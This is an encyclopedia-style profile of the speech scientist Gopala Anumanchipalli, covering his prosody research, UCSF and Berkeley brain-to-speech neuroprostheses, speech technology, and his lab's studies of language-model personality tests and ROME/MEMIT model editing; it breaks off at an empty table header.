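# Gopala Anumanchipalli: decoding speech from the brain, and research on editing language models

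## Training and career: from speech synthesis to a Berkeley laboratory

Gopala Anumanchipalli is a speech scientist on the electrical engineering and computer science faculty at the University of California, Berkeley, with a second post in neurological surgery at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). His best-known work is on speech neuroprostheses, devices that record brain activity and turn attempted speech into text or sound for people who can no longer talk. Since 2023 his laboratory has also worked on large language models, which are neural networks trained on text to predict the next word or word fragment. His doctoral student Akshat Gupta has led most of the papers on language models. The papers are about how reliably researchers can measure such a model, and what happens to it when someone alters a few of its weights (the numbers set during training) to change a single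 fact.

Anumanchipalli trained in speech synthesis, the generation of artificial speech by computer, rather than in brain decoding or language model editing. He specialized in prosody, the pitch, timing and emphasis of speech as distinct from its words.

### Degrees and posts

Anumanchipalli took bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, finishing in 2008, according to his UCSF faculty profile, *Gopala Anumanchipalli, PhD*. In June 2013 he earned two doctorates through CMU Portugal, a joint programme, one in language and information technologies from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and one in electrical and computer engineering from Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon. His joint advisers were Alan W Black at Carnegie Mellon and Luís Oliveira in Lisbon, and his thesis topic was prosody for speech synthesis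 and voice conversion, within and across languages, according to the notice for a talk he gave that March (Anumanchipalli, 2013, in *Speech Translation*).

He then became a postdoctoral fellow with Edward Chang, a neurosurgeon at UCSF who studies how the brain produces speech. UCSF lists the fellowship with the date May 2017, which is probably when it ended, since the other dates in the list mark the completion of degrees and he had published with Chang by 2016.

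Anumanchipalli's Berkeley appointment probably began in 2021 or a little earlier. Lian writes on a personal web page, *Jiachen Lian (连甲琛)*, of starting a Berkeley doctorate in August 2021, and the university's artificial intelligence research laboratory lists Anumanchipalli as Lian's adviser (BAIR, 2026). Ellery's 2025 news release gives Anumanchipalli's full title as Robert E. and Beverly A. Brooks Assistant Professor of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences. He is also an assistant professor at UCSF.

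### Carrying emphasis across languages

When Anumanchipalli was a student, speech translation systems ran three programs in sequence. A recogniser converted speech to text, a translation program converted that text into the other language, and a synthesiser read out the result. The first step lost the speaker's emphasis, because plain text does not record it. Someone saying in Portuguese that the torch is a handy invention could stress the word for "torch" or the word for "handy", and the English voice would use the same intonation for both.

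In 2012 Anumanchipalli, Oliveira and Black, in *Intent Transfer in Speech-to-Speech Machine Translation*, proposed a way to transfer emphasis from the source speech to the translated speech without passing it through the text. Their method finds the stressed word in the source recording, finds its counterpart in the translation, and adjusts the synthesiser's pitch on that word. They dealt only with pitch, although speakers also stress a word by making it louder or longer.

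The idea depends on speakers of both languages stressing corresponding words, and they checked this first. No suitable English and Portuguese recordings existed, so they made some. A native Portuguese speaker fluent in English read 84 paragraphs from the bilingual in-flight magazine of the airline TAP, each in Portuguese and then in English, producing about an hour of speech per language. A linguist marked the emphasised words in 75 of the sentences. Software had matched 1,110 pairs of words across the two versions. The linguist had marked the English word in 336 of these pairs, the Portuguese word in 303, and both in 145. If the two sets of marks were unrelated, both words would have been marked in about 92 pairs by chance. So emphasis does tend to carry over, though more than half the time the word matching a marked one had no mark.

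To find stress automatically they used AuToBI, a program that estimates the probability that a word carries a pitch accent. They reduced the pitch curve over each word to four numbers, covering the height of its peak, its duration and the shape of its rise and fall. From accented content words they then collected pairs of these descriptions, *x* for the source word and *y* for its translation, and fitted a Gaussian mixture to them, a model that treats data as a blend of bell-shaped clusters. Within cluster *m*, the expected accent on the translated word is

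E(y | x, m) = μ_y + Σ_yx Σ_xx⁻¹ (x − μ_x)

Here μ_x and μ_y are the cluster's average accents in the two languages, Σ_xx measures how the source accents vary, and Σ_yx measures how the target accents vary with them. The calculation starts from the average target accent and adjusts it according to how far the source accent is from its own average. The system averages the results over all clusters, weighting each cluster by the probability that *x* belongs to it. It then combines 40% of this converted pitch with 60% of the synthesiser's default pitch, and leaves function words such as "the" unchanged.

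For the test, they held back a tenth of the sentences and compared the synthetic pitch curves with the speaker's real ones. They did the same with a smaller English and German collection of 145 sentences.

| Direction | Pitch error, default | Pitch error, with transfer | Correlation, default | Correlation, with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Portuguese | 17.60 | 16.59 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
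| Portuguese to English | 15.90 | 15.30 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| English to German | 11.93 | 10.98 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| German to English | 10.27 | 10.17 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Anumanchipalli and colleagues called the method consistently effective in all the language pairs. The error fell in every direction, by between 1% and 8%, but the correlation with the real curve dropped for English to German and did not change for German to English. There were about fourteen German test sentences, so neither correlation result means much. The real curve was also a rough standard for comparison, since nobody had told the speaker to keep the same emphasis in both readings. The most persuasive evidence is a demonstration using three Portuguese versions of the torch sentence, each stressing a different word. The English pitch curve peaked in a different place for each version. They ran no listening test, so they did not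 establish whether a person would notice the difference.

### The move to neuroscience

Anumanchipalli went into speech research because "Computers couldn't speak like us," he told Williams (2023) in the Berkeley profile *Can computers speak for us?* During his graduate work he came to think that engineering alone could not make programs imitate human speech well, because science knew too little about how the brain processes and forms language. This led him to a fellowship with Chang. He recalls asking at the interview whether it would ever be possible to let people speak again after they had lost the ability, which then seemed "a real moonshot."

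This is a recollection from ten years later, but the papers are consistent with it. The earliest UCSF paper in his list, from 2016, describes a way to image the articulators (the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx, which move to shape speech) while recording from the brain. Speech synthesis had given him a way to describe sound. At UCSF, he and Chang's group studied the movements that produce the sound and the brain activity that controls those movements, then built devices that generate speech from that activity.

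### The Berkeley Speech Group

At Berkeley he has continued to work on ordinary speech technology as well as brain decoding, with a strong medical focus. Williams describes plans to let people with progressive diseases such as ALS bank their voices before they lose them, and to track the speech of children and people recovering from strokes.

Tracking of that kind needs software that detects mistakes. Standard speech recognition does this poorly because it is designed to recover the sentence the speaker meant, so it tends to delete the repetitions and slips that a clinician wants to count. The group has built a series of detectors for disfluent speech, including YOLO-Stutter and Stutter-Solver in 2024. ML Anthology's *Anumanchipalli, Gopala* also lists a more general system, Scalable Speech Dysfluency Modeling, at NeurIPS that year.

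Vonk, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based speech error detection to differentiate primary progressive aphasia variants*, later tested a lighter version of that general system on primary progressive aphasia, a degenerative disease that selectively impairs speech and language. Two of its variants are hard to tell apart. People with the nonfluent variant largely have trouble producing sounds, while people with the logopenic variant have trouble selecting them. The distinction matters because the logopenic form usually comes from Alzheimer's disease and the nonfluent form does not. The team, with Anumanchipalli among its senior members, used recordings of 104 people reading a short standard passage aloud: 40 with each variant and 24 healthy controls.

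The software transcribes the speech sounds the person produced, aligns them with the sounds in the passage, and classifies each mismatch as an error such as a deletion, insertion, replacement or repetition. A clinician can therefore check every reported error against the recording. Two of the ten error types appeared too rarely to use, but the nonfluent group made more errors of each of the other eight types than the logopenic group. Within the nonfluent group, error rates also rose with speech pathologists' severity ratings, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.6.

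Sorting individual patients went less well. A classifier using the eight error rates reached an AUC of 0.798 on patients held out of training. The AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random nonfluent patient above a random logopenic one, so guessing would give 0.5. The held-out set had only about 28 people, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.625 to 0.972, and cross-validation on the remaining patients gave 0.714. Vonk and colleagues call this accurate, which seems too strong. The nonfluent group also took much longer to read the passage, 107 seconds on average against 77. A rough calculation from the means and spreads, assuming bell-shaped distributions, suggests that reading time alone would give an AUC of about 0.70. The software mainly adds an itemised list of errors. After adjustment for age, education and disease severity, it did not separate logopenic patients from healthy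 readers.

Much of the group's other work returns to the articulators. *Coding Speech through Vocal Tract Kinematics* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPARC, a pair of models. One converts a recording into traces of articulator movement, plus pitch and loudness, and the other converts the traces back into sound. A separate code represents the texture of the individual voice. Replacing that code with another speaker's produces the same movements in the other speaker's voice with the accent intact, which is one way to do voice conversion.

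SPARC was too slow for live use. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RT-VC*, replaced its components with faster ones that use almost no future audio. This cut the delay to 61.4 milliseconds on a laptop processor, made up of 32 for look-ahead, 15 to collect a chunk of sound and 14.4 to process it. StreamVC, the best earlier system, had a published delay of 70.8 milliseconds. Its code was not public, so Liu and colleagues used its published figures instead of running both systems on one machine, and the 13% gain is only approximate. Quality was similar. The word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words intended) was 6.69%, against 6.22% for StreamVC.

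*StyleStream 2.0* (Liu, Lee and Anumanchipalli, 2026) converts timbre, accent and emotion together, but with a longer delay of 520 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. One network strips the style from the incoming speech. It was trained to recognise text through a bottleneck of just 45 codes, which can carry little besides the words. A second network rebuilds the speech in the new style. The user can supply a sample of the target voice or describe its age, gender, accent and emotion in writing.

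Sylber, the group's most general piece of speech technology, has Gupta and his old adviser Black among its authors. Language models that work directly on speech first cut it into units called tokens, typically 25 to 75 a second, and the computation needed in the usual kind of network grows with the square of the sequence's length. *Sylber* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cuts speech into syllables instead, averaging 4.27 tokens a second. The researchers started from rough syllable boundaries that their earlier model had found without labels. They then trained a new model to output, at every instant within a segment, the average of the earlier model's output over that segment, and repeated the process with the improved boundaries. The resulting output is nearly flat within a syllable and jumps between syllables, so a single quick pass can find the edges. The boundaries were almost as accurate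 in Spanish and Mandarin as in English, although the training data were all English audiobooks.

The compression loses some information. Speech rebuilt from Sylber's best set of tokens had a word error rate of 7.95%, against 5.04% for tokens from HuBERT, a standard speech model, which came at nearly eight times the rate. Assigning each syllable to one of a fixed set of tokens also flattened the intonation, although HuBERT's tokens kept even less of the pitch. The syllables worked well as input for a language model. A network with 125 million parameters slightly beat one with 13 billion at telling grammatical from ungrammatical speech (60.5% against 59.2%), but did clearly worse at telling real words from invented ones (76.3% against 84.1%).

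*Scaling Spoken Language Models with Syllabic Speech Tokenization* (2025) later confirmed the saving in computation, cutting a spoken language model's training time from 8.5 hours to 3 by replacing HuBERT tokens with Sylber's. *ZeroSyl* (2026) has since found syllables more accurately than Sylber with a simpler method, scoring 75% against 71% on a standard measure of boundary accuracy.

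## Turning brain activity into speech, 2018 to 2025

Anumanchipalli had been working on the articulators since his fellowship with Chang, well before the Berkeley group used them to convert voices. At UCSF, the question was whether the brain's speech areas, while a person talks, represent the intended sounds or the movements that produce them. The answer matters for a speech neuroprosthesis because a decoder should work better if it predicts what the brain signals encode.

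### Movements in the speech cortex

Chang's group studied this in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes on the surface of the brain, a recording method called electrocorticography (ECoG). The relevant electrodes covered the sensorimotor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement and registers touch. Tracking the articulators during these recordings is difficult because several are hidden inside the mouth and throat. *High-Resolution, Non-Invasive Imaging of Upper Vocal Tract Articulators* (Bouchard, Conant and colleagues, 2016), Anumanchipalli's earliest listed UCSF paper, addressed this problem with an imaging system demonstrated on six speakers. He was third of the seven authors.

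In *Encoding of Articulatory Kinematic Trajectories in Human Speech Sensorimotor Cortex* (2018), the graduate student Josh Chartier, Anumanchipalli, Keith Johnson and Chang used neural networks to infer each patient's articulator movements from the sound of their voice. The patients spoke natural sentences that together contained every sound of English. The activity at a single electrode typically matched a coordinated movement of several articulators towards one shape of the vocal tract and back again. The activity for a given speech sound also depended on the sounds around it, just as people saying "stew" begin rounding their lips for the vowel during the "s". Chartier and Anumanchipalli probably shared first authorship, since slides from a talk by Chang, posted by Washington Health, put an asterisk beside both names.

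The researchers had calculated the movements from the sound, so the two were bound to be related. This makes the study weaker evidence for movements over sounds than if they had measured the movements directly. Better evidence came five years later from a woman who made no sound.

### A decoder in two stages

Anumanchipalli and Chartier reasoned that if the cortex encodes movements, a decoder should recover the movements first and then work out the sound. They tested this with Chang in *Speech synthesis from neural decoding of spoken sentences* (*Nature*, 2019), on which they were joint first authors. Five epilepsy patients with intact speech read several hundred sentences aloud during ECoG recording. The researchers worked out the articulator movements behind each sentence from the audio and used them to train two recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence while carrying information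 from one moment to the next. One network converted brain activity into movements, and the other converted movements into sound.

The middle stage helps partly because the relationship between movement and sound is complicated. A decoder that goes straight from brain to sound has to learn that relationship as well as the neural code, and brain recordings are scarce. In a two-stage decoder, the second network can learn the relationship without any brain data. The decoded movements were also similar from one speaker to another, so a component trained on one person could work for someone else. Chang said in NIH's *Scientists translate brain signals into speech sounds* (2019) that this is useful because data from paralysed patients are much harder to collect, and people who can speak could supply part of the training data.

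The two-stage system produced significantly better speech than direct decoding, according to UCSF's *Synthetic Speech Generated from Brain Recordings* (2019). The team's November 2018 preprint, *Intelligible speech synthesis from neural decoding of spoken sentences*, reported robust decoding from as little as 25 minutes of recordings.

Hundreds of online listeners then transcribed the synthetic sentences, choosing each word from a list. With 25 words to choose from, they identified 69% of the words and got 43% of the sentences entirely right. With 50 words, the figures fell to 47% and 21%. Guessing at random from 25 words would get only 4% of the words right, so the speech carried a lot of information, but the lists gave listeners far more help than they would have in an ordinary conversation. Slow sounds such as "sh" came out well, while abrupt ones such as "b" and "p" were blurred.

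One participant also mouthed sentences silently, and the system still produced intelligible speech. This was a step towards helping patients who cannot make a sound, though a person miming still moves their mouth normally. UCSF said the next big test was whether someone who could not speak could use such a system without training it on their own voice.

### Words from a man who could not speak

Paralysis removes both the audio and the timing that the 2019 method relied on. It was also unclear whether the speech cortex would still produce usable signals after years without speech. In the one partial precedent, *A Wireless Brain-Machine Interface for Real-Time Speech Synthesis* (Guenther, Brumberg and colleagues, 2009), a paralysed man generated vowel sounds through an implant, but no full words.

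In *Neuroprosthesis for Decoding Speech in a Paralyzed Person with Anarthria* (2021), Moses, Metzger and colleagues decoded words and sentences from brain activity. Anumanchipalli was fourth of 13 authors, after three joint first authors. The participant, a 36-year-old man with anarthria (the loss of the ability to articulate speech), had had a brainstem stroke at 20. He normally typed with small head movements, at about five correct words a minute. Surgeons placed 128 electrodes over his speech cortex in February 2019. Over 81 weeks, the team recorded 22 hours of brain activity as he tried to say individual words from a list of 50.

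This system produced only text and had no articulatory stage. One network detected each attempt to speak, and a second estimated the probability that the attempted word was each of the 50 words. A language model, trained on sentences made from the same words, estimated which word was likely to come next. A search algorithm combined the two sets of probabilities, revising earlier words as later ones arrived.

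In 150 real-time trials with preset sentences, the median word error rate was 25.6%, at a median speed of 15.2 words a minute. Without the language model, the median error rate was 60.5%. The language model could not have produced the result by itself, since sentences it generated at random had an error rate of 92.1%. On isolated words, using brain activity alone, the classifier was right 47.1% of the time, against 2% by chance.

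Moses and colleagues had shown that the signals survive more than 15 years without speech, but their system's vocabulary was only 50 words. The following year, Metzger, Liu and colleagues (2022) got around this limit in *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* by having a participant spell words through silent speech attempts. Anumanchipalli was eighth of 11 authors. The vocabulary grew to about 1,150 words, with 94% accuracy, but the speed dropped to 29 characters, or roughly seven words, a minute, according to Popular Science's *New implant helps patient spell out entire sentences using only brain signals*.

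### Training without sound or timing

The 2023 system again decoded whole sentences, and was several times faster. *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* (Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues, 2023) describes work with a 47-year-old woman, known publicly as Ann, who had lost her speech to a brainstem stroke 18 years earlier. Anumanchipalli was the 14th of 15 authors, and Chang was last. Kaylo Littlejohn, one of the lead authors, was a Berkeley doctoral student whom Anumanchipalli and Chang advised, according to Blackrock Neurotech's *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control using ECoG*.

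Ann's implant had 253 electrodes. In each trial she read a sentence on a screen and silently tried to say it. The researchers therefore knew which speech sounds she was attempting and in what order, but not when she attempted each one. To deal with this, they used connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method from speech recognition.

At each step of 120 milliseconds, the text network gave a probability to each of 39 speech sounds, to silence and to a "blank". A sequence of these labels collapses to a pronunciation when repeated labels are merged and blanks removed. The word "she", for instance, has two sounds, *sh* and *ee*. Over five steps, both *sh sh ee ee ee* and *blank sh sh ee blank* collapse to it. CTC adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that collapse to the right answer:

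P(y | x) = Σ_π ∏_t p_t(π_t | x)

Here *x* is the brain activity, *y* is the correct series of sounds, and *π* is any step-by-step labelling that collapses to *y*. The probability of one labelling is the product of its labels' probabilities over all time steps *t*, and the sum adds up the probabilities of all such labellings. Training raises this total, so the network can learn a timing for the sounds without being given one.

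Producing a voice also required recorded speech to imitate. A recruited man read the smaller sentence sets aloud, and a text-to-speech program read the largest. The speech model HuBERT converted these recordings into sequences drawn from 100 sound units. A second network learned, again with CTC, to predict the units from Ann's brain activity, and existing software turned the predicted units into audible speech. To make the result resemble Ann's own voice, a voice conversion program needed only a short clip from a video made before her stroke.

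After 13 days of data collection, the researchers tested the text decoder on 249 sentences it had not trained on, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,024 words. The median speed was 78.3 words a minute, compared with about 14 on the device she normally used. The median word error rate was 25.5%. In simulations with a vocabulary of 39,378 words, the error rate was 27.6%.

Metzger and colleagues note that speech recognition generally becomes useful below an error rate of 30%, but individual sentences varied widely around the average. About 45% were decoded perfectly. In roughly a third, more than 38% of the words were wrong; "How is your cold", for example, was decoded as "Your old". The reported speed counts incorrect words too, so the system probably produced nearer 60 correct words a minute.

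The 2023 system's synthetic voice was less reliable than its text. Listeners' transcriptions of the voice had a median word error rate of 8.2% for a set of 50 stock phrases, 28.2% for 529 phrases and 54.4% for the general sentences. For unrestricted speech, the system produced usable text but poor audio. The voice network had no language model to correct its mistakes, and listeners could correct only some of them.

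The same network design also animated the face of an on-screen avatar. People who watched silent animations of the general sentences picked the correct sentence from two options 74.3% of the time.

Ann's recordings also gave a firmer test of the 2018 finding. In her brain activity, speech sounds were grouped by the part of the mouth that makes them, even though she had not spoken for 18 years. Electrodes that responded strongly to sounds made with the front of the tongue also responded when she tried to raise her tongue (a correlation of 0.84), and those for lip sounds responded when she tried to pucker her lips (0.89). Since these attempts involved no speech or sound, the pattern is hard to explain unless the cortex encodes movements.

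### Streaming the voice

For general sentences, the 2023 voice network processed a 7.5-second window of brain activity and used later activity to interpret earlier activity, so Ann had to wait about eight seconds to hear a sentence. Littlejohn, Cho and colleagues (2025) set out to remove this wait in *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication*. Both lead authors were Berkeley doctoral students. Anumanchipalli, co-principal investigator with Chang, was last of the 16 authors, the position that usually goes to the senior researcher in this field.

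The team switched to a recurrent neural network transducer, a design that predicts each new piece of output from the input so far and its own earlier output, without needing the rest of the sentence. The system decodes in 80-millisecond steps, which Anumanchipalli described in NewsNation's *A stroke survivor speaks again* as about half a syllable each. The first sound came within a second of the brain signal marking the start of an attempt to speak, he told Ellery, and accuracy was as high as with the slower method. Ann reported feeling more in control of the voice.

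He also told Ellery that the device could decode continuously, so Ann could keep speaking without interruption. But Littlejohn and colleagues demonstrated indefinite decoding only offline, with recorded brain activity. They also showed that the method worked with other sensors, including electrodes that penetrate the brain and facial sensors that measure muscle activity.

Anumanchipalli said that researchers do not always know whether large AI systems are learning and adapting, or only matching patterns and repeating parts of their training data. A speech decoder might only be recognising whole words from its training data, so the team tested it on 26 words outside its training vocabulary, the NATO alphabet's "Alpha", "Bravo", "Charlie" and so on. He said the model handled them well, and took this as evidence that it had learned "the building blocks of sound or voice."

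That is a reasonable conclusion, since a system that stored only whole words would have had nothing to retrieve. But the test was easy in some respects. Ann had silently practised the same 26 words at every session of the 2023 study, so her attempts were probably unusually consistent. The test also used only single words from a short fixed list, so it does not establish how well the system would handle unfamiliar words in conversation.

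### How other groups' systems compare

The 2023 avatar paper appeared on the same day as a competing paper from Stanford, *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023). The Stanford participant, a woman who could no longer speak clearly, reached 62 words a minute. The 2026 review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports an error rate of 23.8% with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Ann's system was somewhat faster, but Stanford's handled far more words at about the same accuracy. Willett cautioned that the Stanford system was a proof of concept and not yet a device for everyday life (Brown University, 2023).

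A group at the University of California, Davis has since achieved much higher accuracy. Its participant, a man with paralysis from ALS, has 256 electrodes that penetrate the cortex. The group's first system for him, described in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, reached 97.5% word accuracy. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report later tests in which he either voiced the sentences as best he could or attempted them silently.

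| System | Electrodes | Vocabulary | Words a minute | Word error rate, prompted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF, 2021 | On the surface | 50 | 15.2 | 25.6% |
| UCSF and Berkeley, 2023 | On the surface | 1,024 | 78.3 | 25.5% |
| Stanford, 2023 | Penetrating | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| UC Davis, 2026, voiced | Penetrating | 125,000 | 30.6 | Under 1% |
| UC Davis, 2026, silent | Penetrating | 125,000 | 49.7 | 3.5% |

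Penetrating electrodes can pick up individual neurons, which may account for some of the difference. Surface electrodes have an advantage in stability. In 2023 the researchers stopped updating a classifier of Ann's 26 code words, and it still averaged 96.8% over the next 19 sessions, and accuracy stayed high after a 61-day break. The Davis decoder, by contrast, recalibrates itself continuously in the background. Each row of the table describes only one person, and the people differ, so these results don't show how much of the gap is due to the electrodes, the decoders or the patients. The Davis participant could still vocalise, for example, while Ann could make only a few simple sounds.

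Wairagkar, Card and colleagues at Davis also built a fast synthetic voice, which let the man hear his decoded voice immediately, change its intonation as he spoke and sing short melodies. Their paper, *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025), came out about two months after the Berkeley and UCSF streaming paper. Anumanchipalli wrote his doctorate on prosody, but his group had not yet added it to Ann's voice. Littlejohn told Ellery that they were still working on decoding changes of tone, pitch and loudness. The training method may be part of the difficulty, because the pitch and emphasis in the stand-in recordings came from another speaker or a computer program, and there was no record of the pitch and emphasis Ann had intended.

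The largest difference is in everyday use. The 2021 participant could not use his system independently, because of rules about handling the connector that passed through his skull. Ann tried unprompted sentences in 2023, but the speeds and error rates all come from prompts on a screen. The Davis participant's carers could set up his system in about 20 minutes, and he could then use it on his own. Over nearly two years he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute.

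He rated 92% of those sentences as at least mostly correct, but 53.3% came out perfectly the first time. He had to correct another 12.9% himself, and 26.1% were only mostly right. Card and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy was not consistently as high in free conversation as with prompts. His sentences were often long, which makes a perfect score harder, and he marked them strictly. Even so, the system got under 1% of words wrong in its best prompted tests but needed correction or left errors in nearly half of his everyday sentences. Ann's text decoder had an error rate of 25.5% on prompted sentences of four to eight words, and would probably do worse in ordinary conversation.

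## The turn to language models, and what repeated editing does to them

The UCSF text decoders used language models to correct their output, but Anumanchipalli's laboratory only began to study the models themselves in 2023, when Akshat Gupta arrived. Gupta had taken a master's degree at Carnegie Mellon, working on speech in languages with little recorded data under Alan W Black, who had also advised Anumanchipalli. Gupta's curriculum vitae then lists two years in JPMorgan's AI research group and a Berkeley doctorate begun in August 2023. Anumanchipalli does not seem to have publicly explained why the laboratory took up language models, or to have discussed AI safety, risk or governance.

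He has also co-authored papers on language models with the Berkeley researchers Kurt Keutzer and Amir Gholami. In *TinyAgent* (2024), Erdogan, Lee and colleagues trained models that can run on a MacBook and operate its apps from spoken or typed requests. These models matched the much larger GPT-4-Turbo at calling the right functions. *LLM2LLM* (2024), by Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues, supplements scarce training data by having a teacher model write new examples based on the ones a student model got wrong. *Plan-and-Act* (2025), by Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, splits a web task between a planner, which writes the high-level steps, and an executor, which carries them out by clicking and typing. Keutzer and Gholami are the last two authors on all three papers, so they probably led the work. Anumanchipalli is last author on the papers with Gupta described below, except for one that Gupta wrote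 before coming to Berkeley.

### Personality questionnaires

In 2023 many researchers were giving language models personality questionnaires that psychologists had written for people. Most used the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The test taker reads statements such as "I am the life of the party" and rates how accurate each one is, usually on a five-point scale.

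Gupta had started questioning this practice at JPMorgan. For *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (May 2023), Song, Gupta and colleagues gave five models about 1,000 such statements, then gave them again with the answer options in reverse order. One model, GPT-NeoX-20B, chose the first option, "very accurate", for 98.9% of the statements. Its openness score was still 3.38 out of 5, close to the human average of 3.44. Agreeing with some statements raises a trait's score and agreeing with others lowers it, so someone who agrees with everything ends up near the middle. With the options reversed, the model scored 2.62, exactly what it would get by continuing to pick whichever option came first.

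Those models had only learned to continue text. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) tested models trained for conversation: ChatGPT and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They used a questionnaire with 60 statements for each trait and three prompts from three earlier studies. One prompt listed the options by letter, another listed them by number, and the third asked for a score from 1 to 5. They then reversed the options or the scale in each prompt.

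ChatGPT's extraversion score was 4.57 with lettered options, 3.22 with numbered options and 2.47 with the plain scale. Reversing the plain scale raised the last score to 3.60. For each model, the researchers made 30 comparisons, half after changing the prompt and half after reversing the options. The differences were statistically significant in 29 comparisons for ChatGPT, and in 24, 26 and 19 for the Llama models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Chance alone would produce one or two significant differences per model. The human studies that Gupta and colleagues cite found that people's scores stay stable when the options change order.

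A researcher can't fix this by finding the best prompt, because the questions have no right answers to check a prompt against. The tests therefore don't measure a stable trait in these models. Some scores suggest that the models were hardly responding to the statements. With the lettered options reversed, the 13-billion-parameter Llama scored exactly 4 on all 60 neuroticism statements and averaged between 3.9 and 4 on every other trait, so it was probably giving the same answer throughout.

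Safdari and colleagues had earlier concluded that personality scores from Google's PaLM model were valid and reliable. Checking this requires answers from many test takers, which they obtained by telling one model to play many characters. Gupta and colleagues object that this is like validating a test on one person doing impressions, which seems fair.

Their own evidence is limited too, because GPT-4 and PaLM refused to answer the questionnaires, which left four models from 2023. It also doesn't show whether a model has consistent habits that another test could measure. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), from another group, adds that a model's description of itself may not match how it behaves in realistic situations.

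### How ROME and MEMIT change a fact

Since then, most of Gupta's work with Anumanchipalli has been on model editing, which means altering a model's weights to change a fact it has learned. Editing is useful because facts go out of date, models learn some of them wrongly, and retraining a large model is expensive. The two methods the laboratory has studied most, ROME and MEMIT, both date from 2022 and share several authors.

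*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME with the example of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a model will continue with "Seattle". The edit is meant to make it continue with "Paris", however someone words the question, without changing anything else.

The first step is to choose a layer. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token (a word or part of a word). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. To find where a fact enters the calculation, Meng and colleagues ran the model normally and saved all its vectors. They ran it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which tended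 to stop it from answering "Seattle". Then they put back the saved vectors one at a time to see which ones restored that answer.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Vectors in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name made a large difference, mostly through the feed-forward parts. ROME therefore edits the feed-forward part of one middle layer.

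Next, ROME finds the vector that stands for the subject, which Meng and colleagues call the key. It runs the model on about 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle" and averages the vectors inside the chosen feed-forward part at the last token. The weights after this point turn the key into an output, called the value, which carries what the model has stored about the Space Needle.

ROME then finds a value that would make the model output "Paris". It leaves the weights alone at this stage and gradually adjusts only this output vector until the model gives "Paris" a high probability. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after the edit changes its city.

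The last step changes the weights so that the Space Needle's key produces the new value. Many changes would do this, and ROME calculates the one that least disturbs the outputs for other keys. It uses a sample of Wikipedia text to estimate what those keys look like.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to make many edits at once. It spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits six layers in order, and each supplies part of the change that turns "Seattle" into "Paris". MEMIT also drops ROME's requirement that the key produce exactly the new value. It uses weights that keep the total error small across the old and new facts, which lets it insert thousands of facts in a single batch. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 98.9%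 of cases.

An edit of this kind works in only one direction. If someone asks the edited model to name a tower in Paris, it won't necessarily name the Space Needle, because the reverse association needs its own edit.

### Editing the same model again and again

MEMIT made its 10,000 edits in one batch, but facts change at different times. Someone maintaining a model would need to edit it repeatedly without losing earlier corrections. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made one edit after another to the same model to test whether this was possible.

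They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME and MEMIT. For comparison, they also used MEND, in which a second network generates the weight changes, and fine-tuning of one layer with a limit on how far the weights could move. They drew four random samples of 1,000 edits from CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements. No subject appeared twice in a sample, so no edit contradicted an earlier one. For MEMIT on GPT-J, they extended the first sample to 2,000 edits.

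They rejected another common collection, zsRE, because it words its facts as questions. About 70% of facts edited in that form did not carry over to ordinary text. After one such edit, GPT-2 XL answered "Harvard University" when asked which college Herb Pomeroy attended, but still completed "Herb Pomeroy attended the college of" with "Oxford University".

The researchers measured the success of new edits, the retention of old ones and performance on other tasks. A new edit counted as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. They also checked a paraphrase of the statement, and facts about similar subjects that should have stayed the same. After an edit to the Space Needle's location, for example, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. To measure retention, they counted how many earlier successes the model had lost after every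 ten edits. The other tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether one statement follows from another, and whether a sentence is grammatical.

With ROME, almost every new edit succeeded at first, but the model slowly got worse. Facts about similar subjects changed when they should not have, earlier edits disappeared, and scores on the other tasks drifted down. Gupta and colleagues call this gradual forgetting. Then, after about 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample, the model collapsed. It lost nearly all its earlier edits, new edits began to fail, and its scores on all four tasks dropped to zero. When the researchers gave a collapsed GPT-J a sentence about the channel that showed *The Tonight Show*, it mostly repeated "CBS".

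| Method | New edits | Earlier edits | Other tasks | Edits before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
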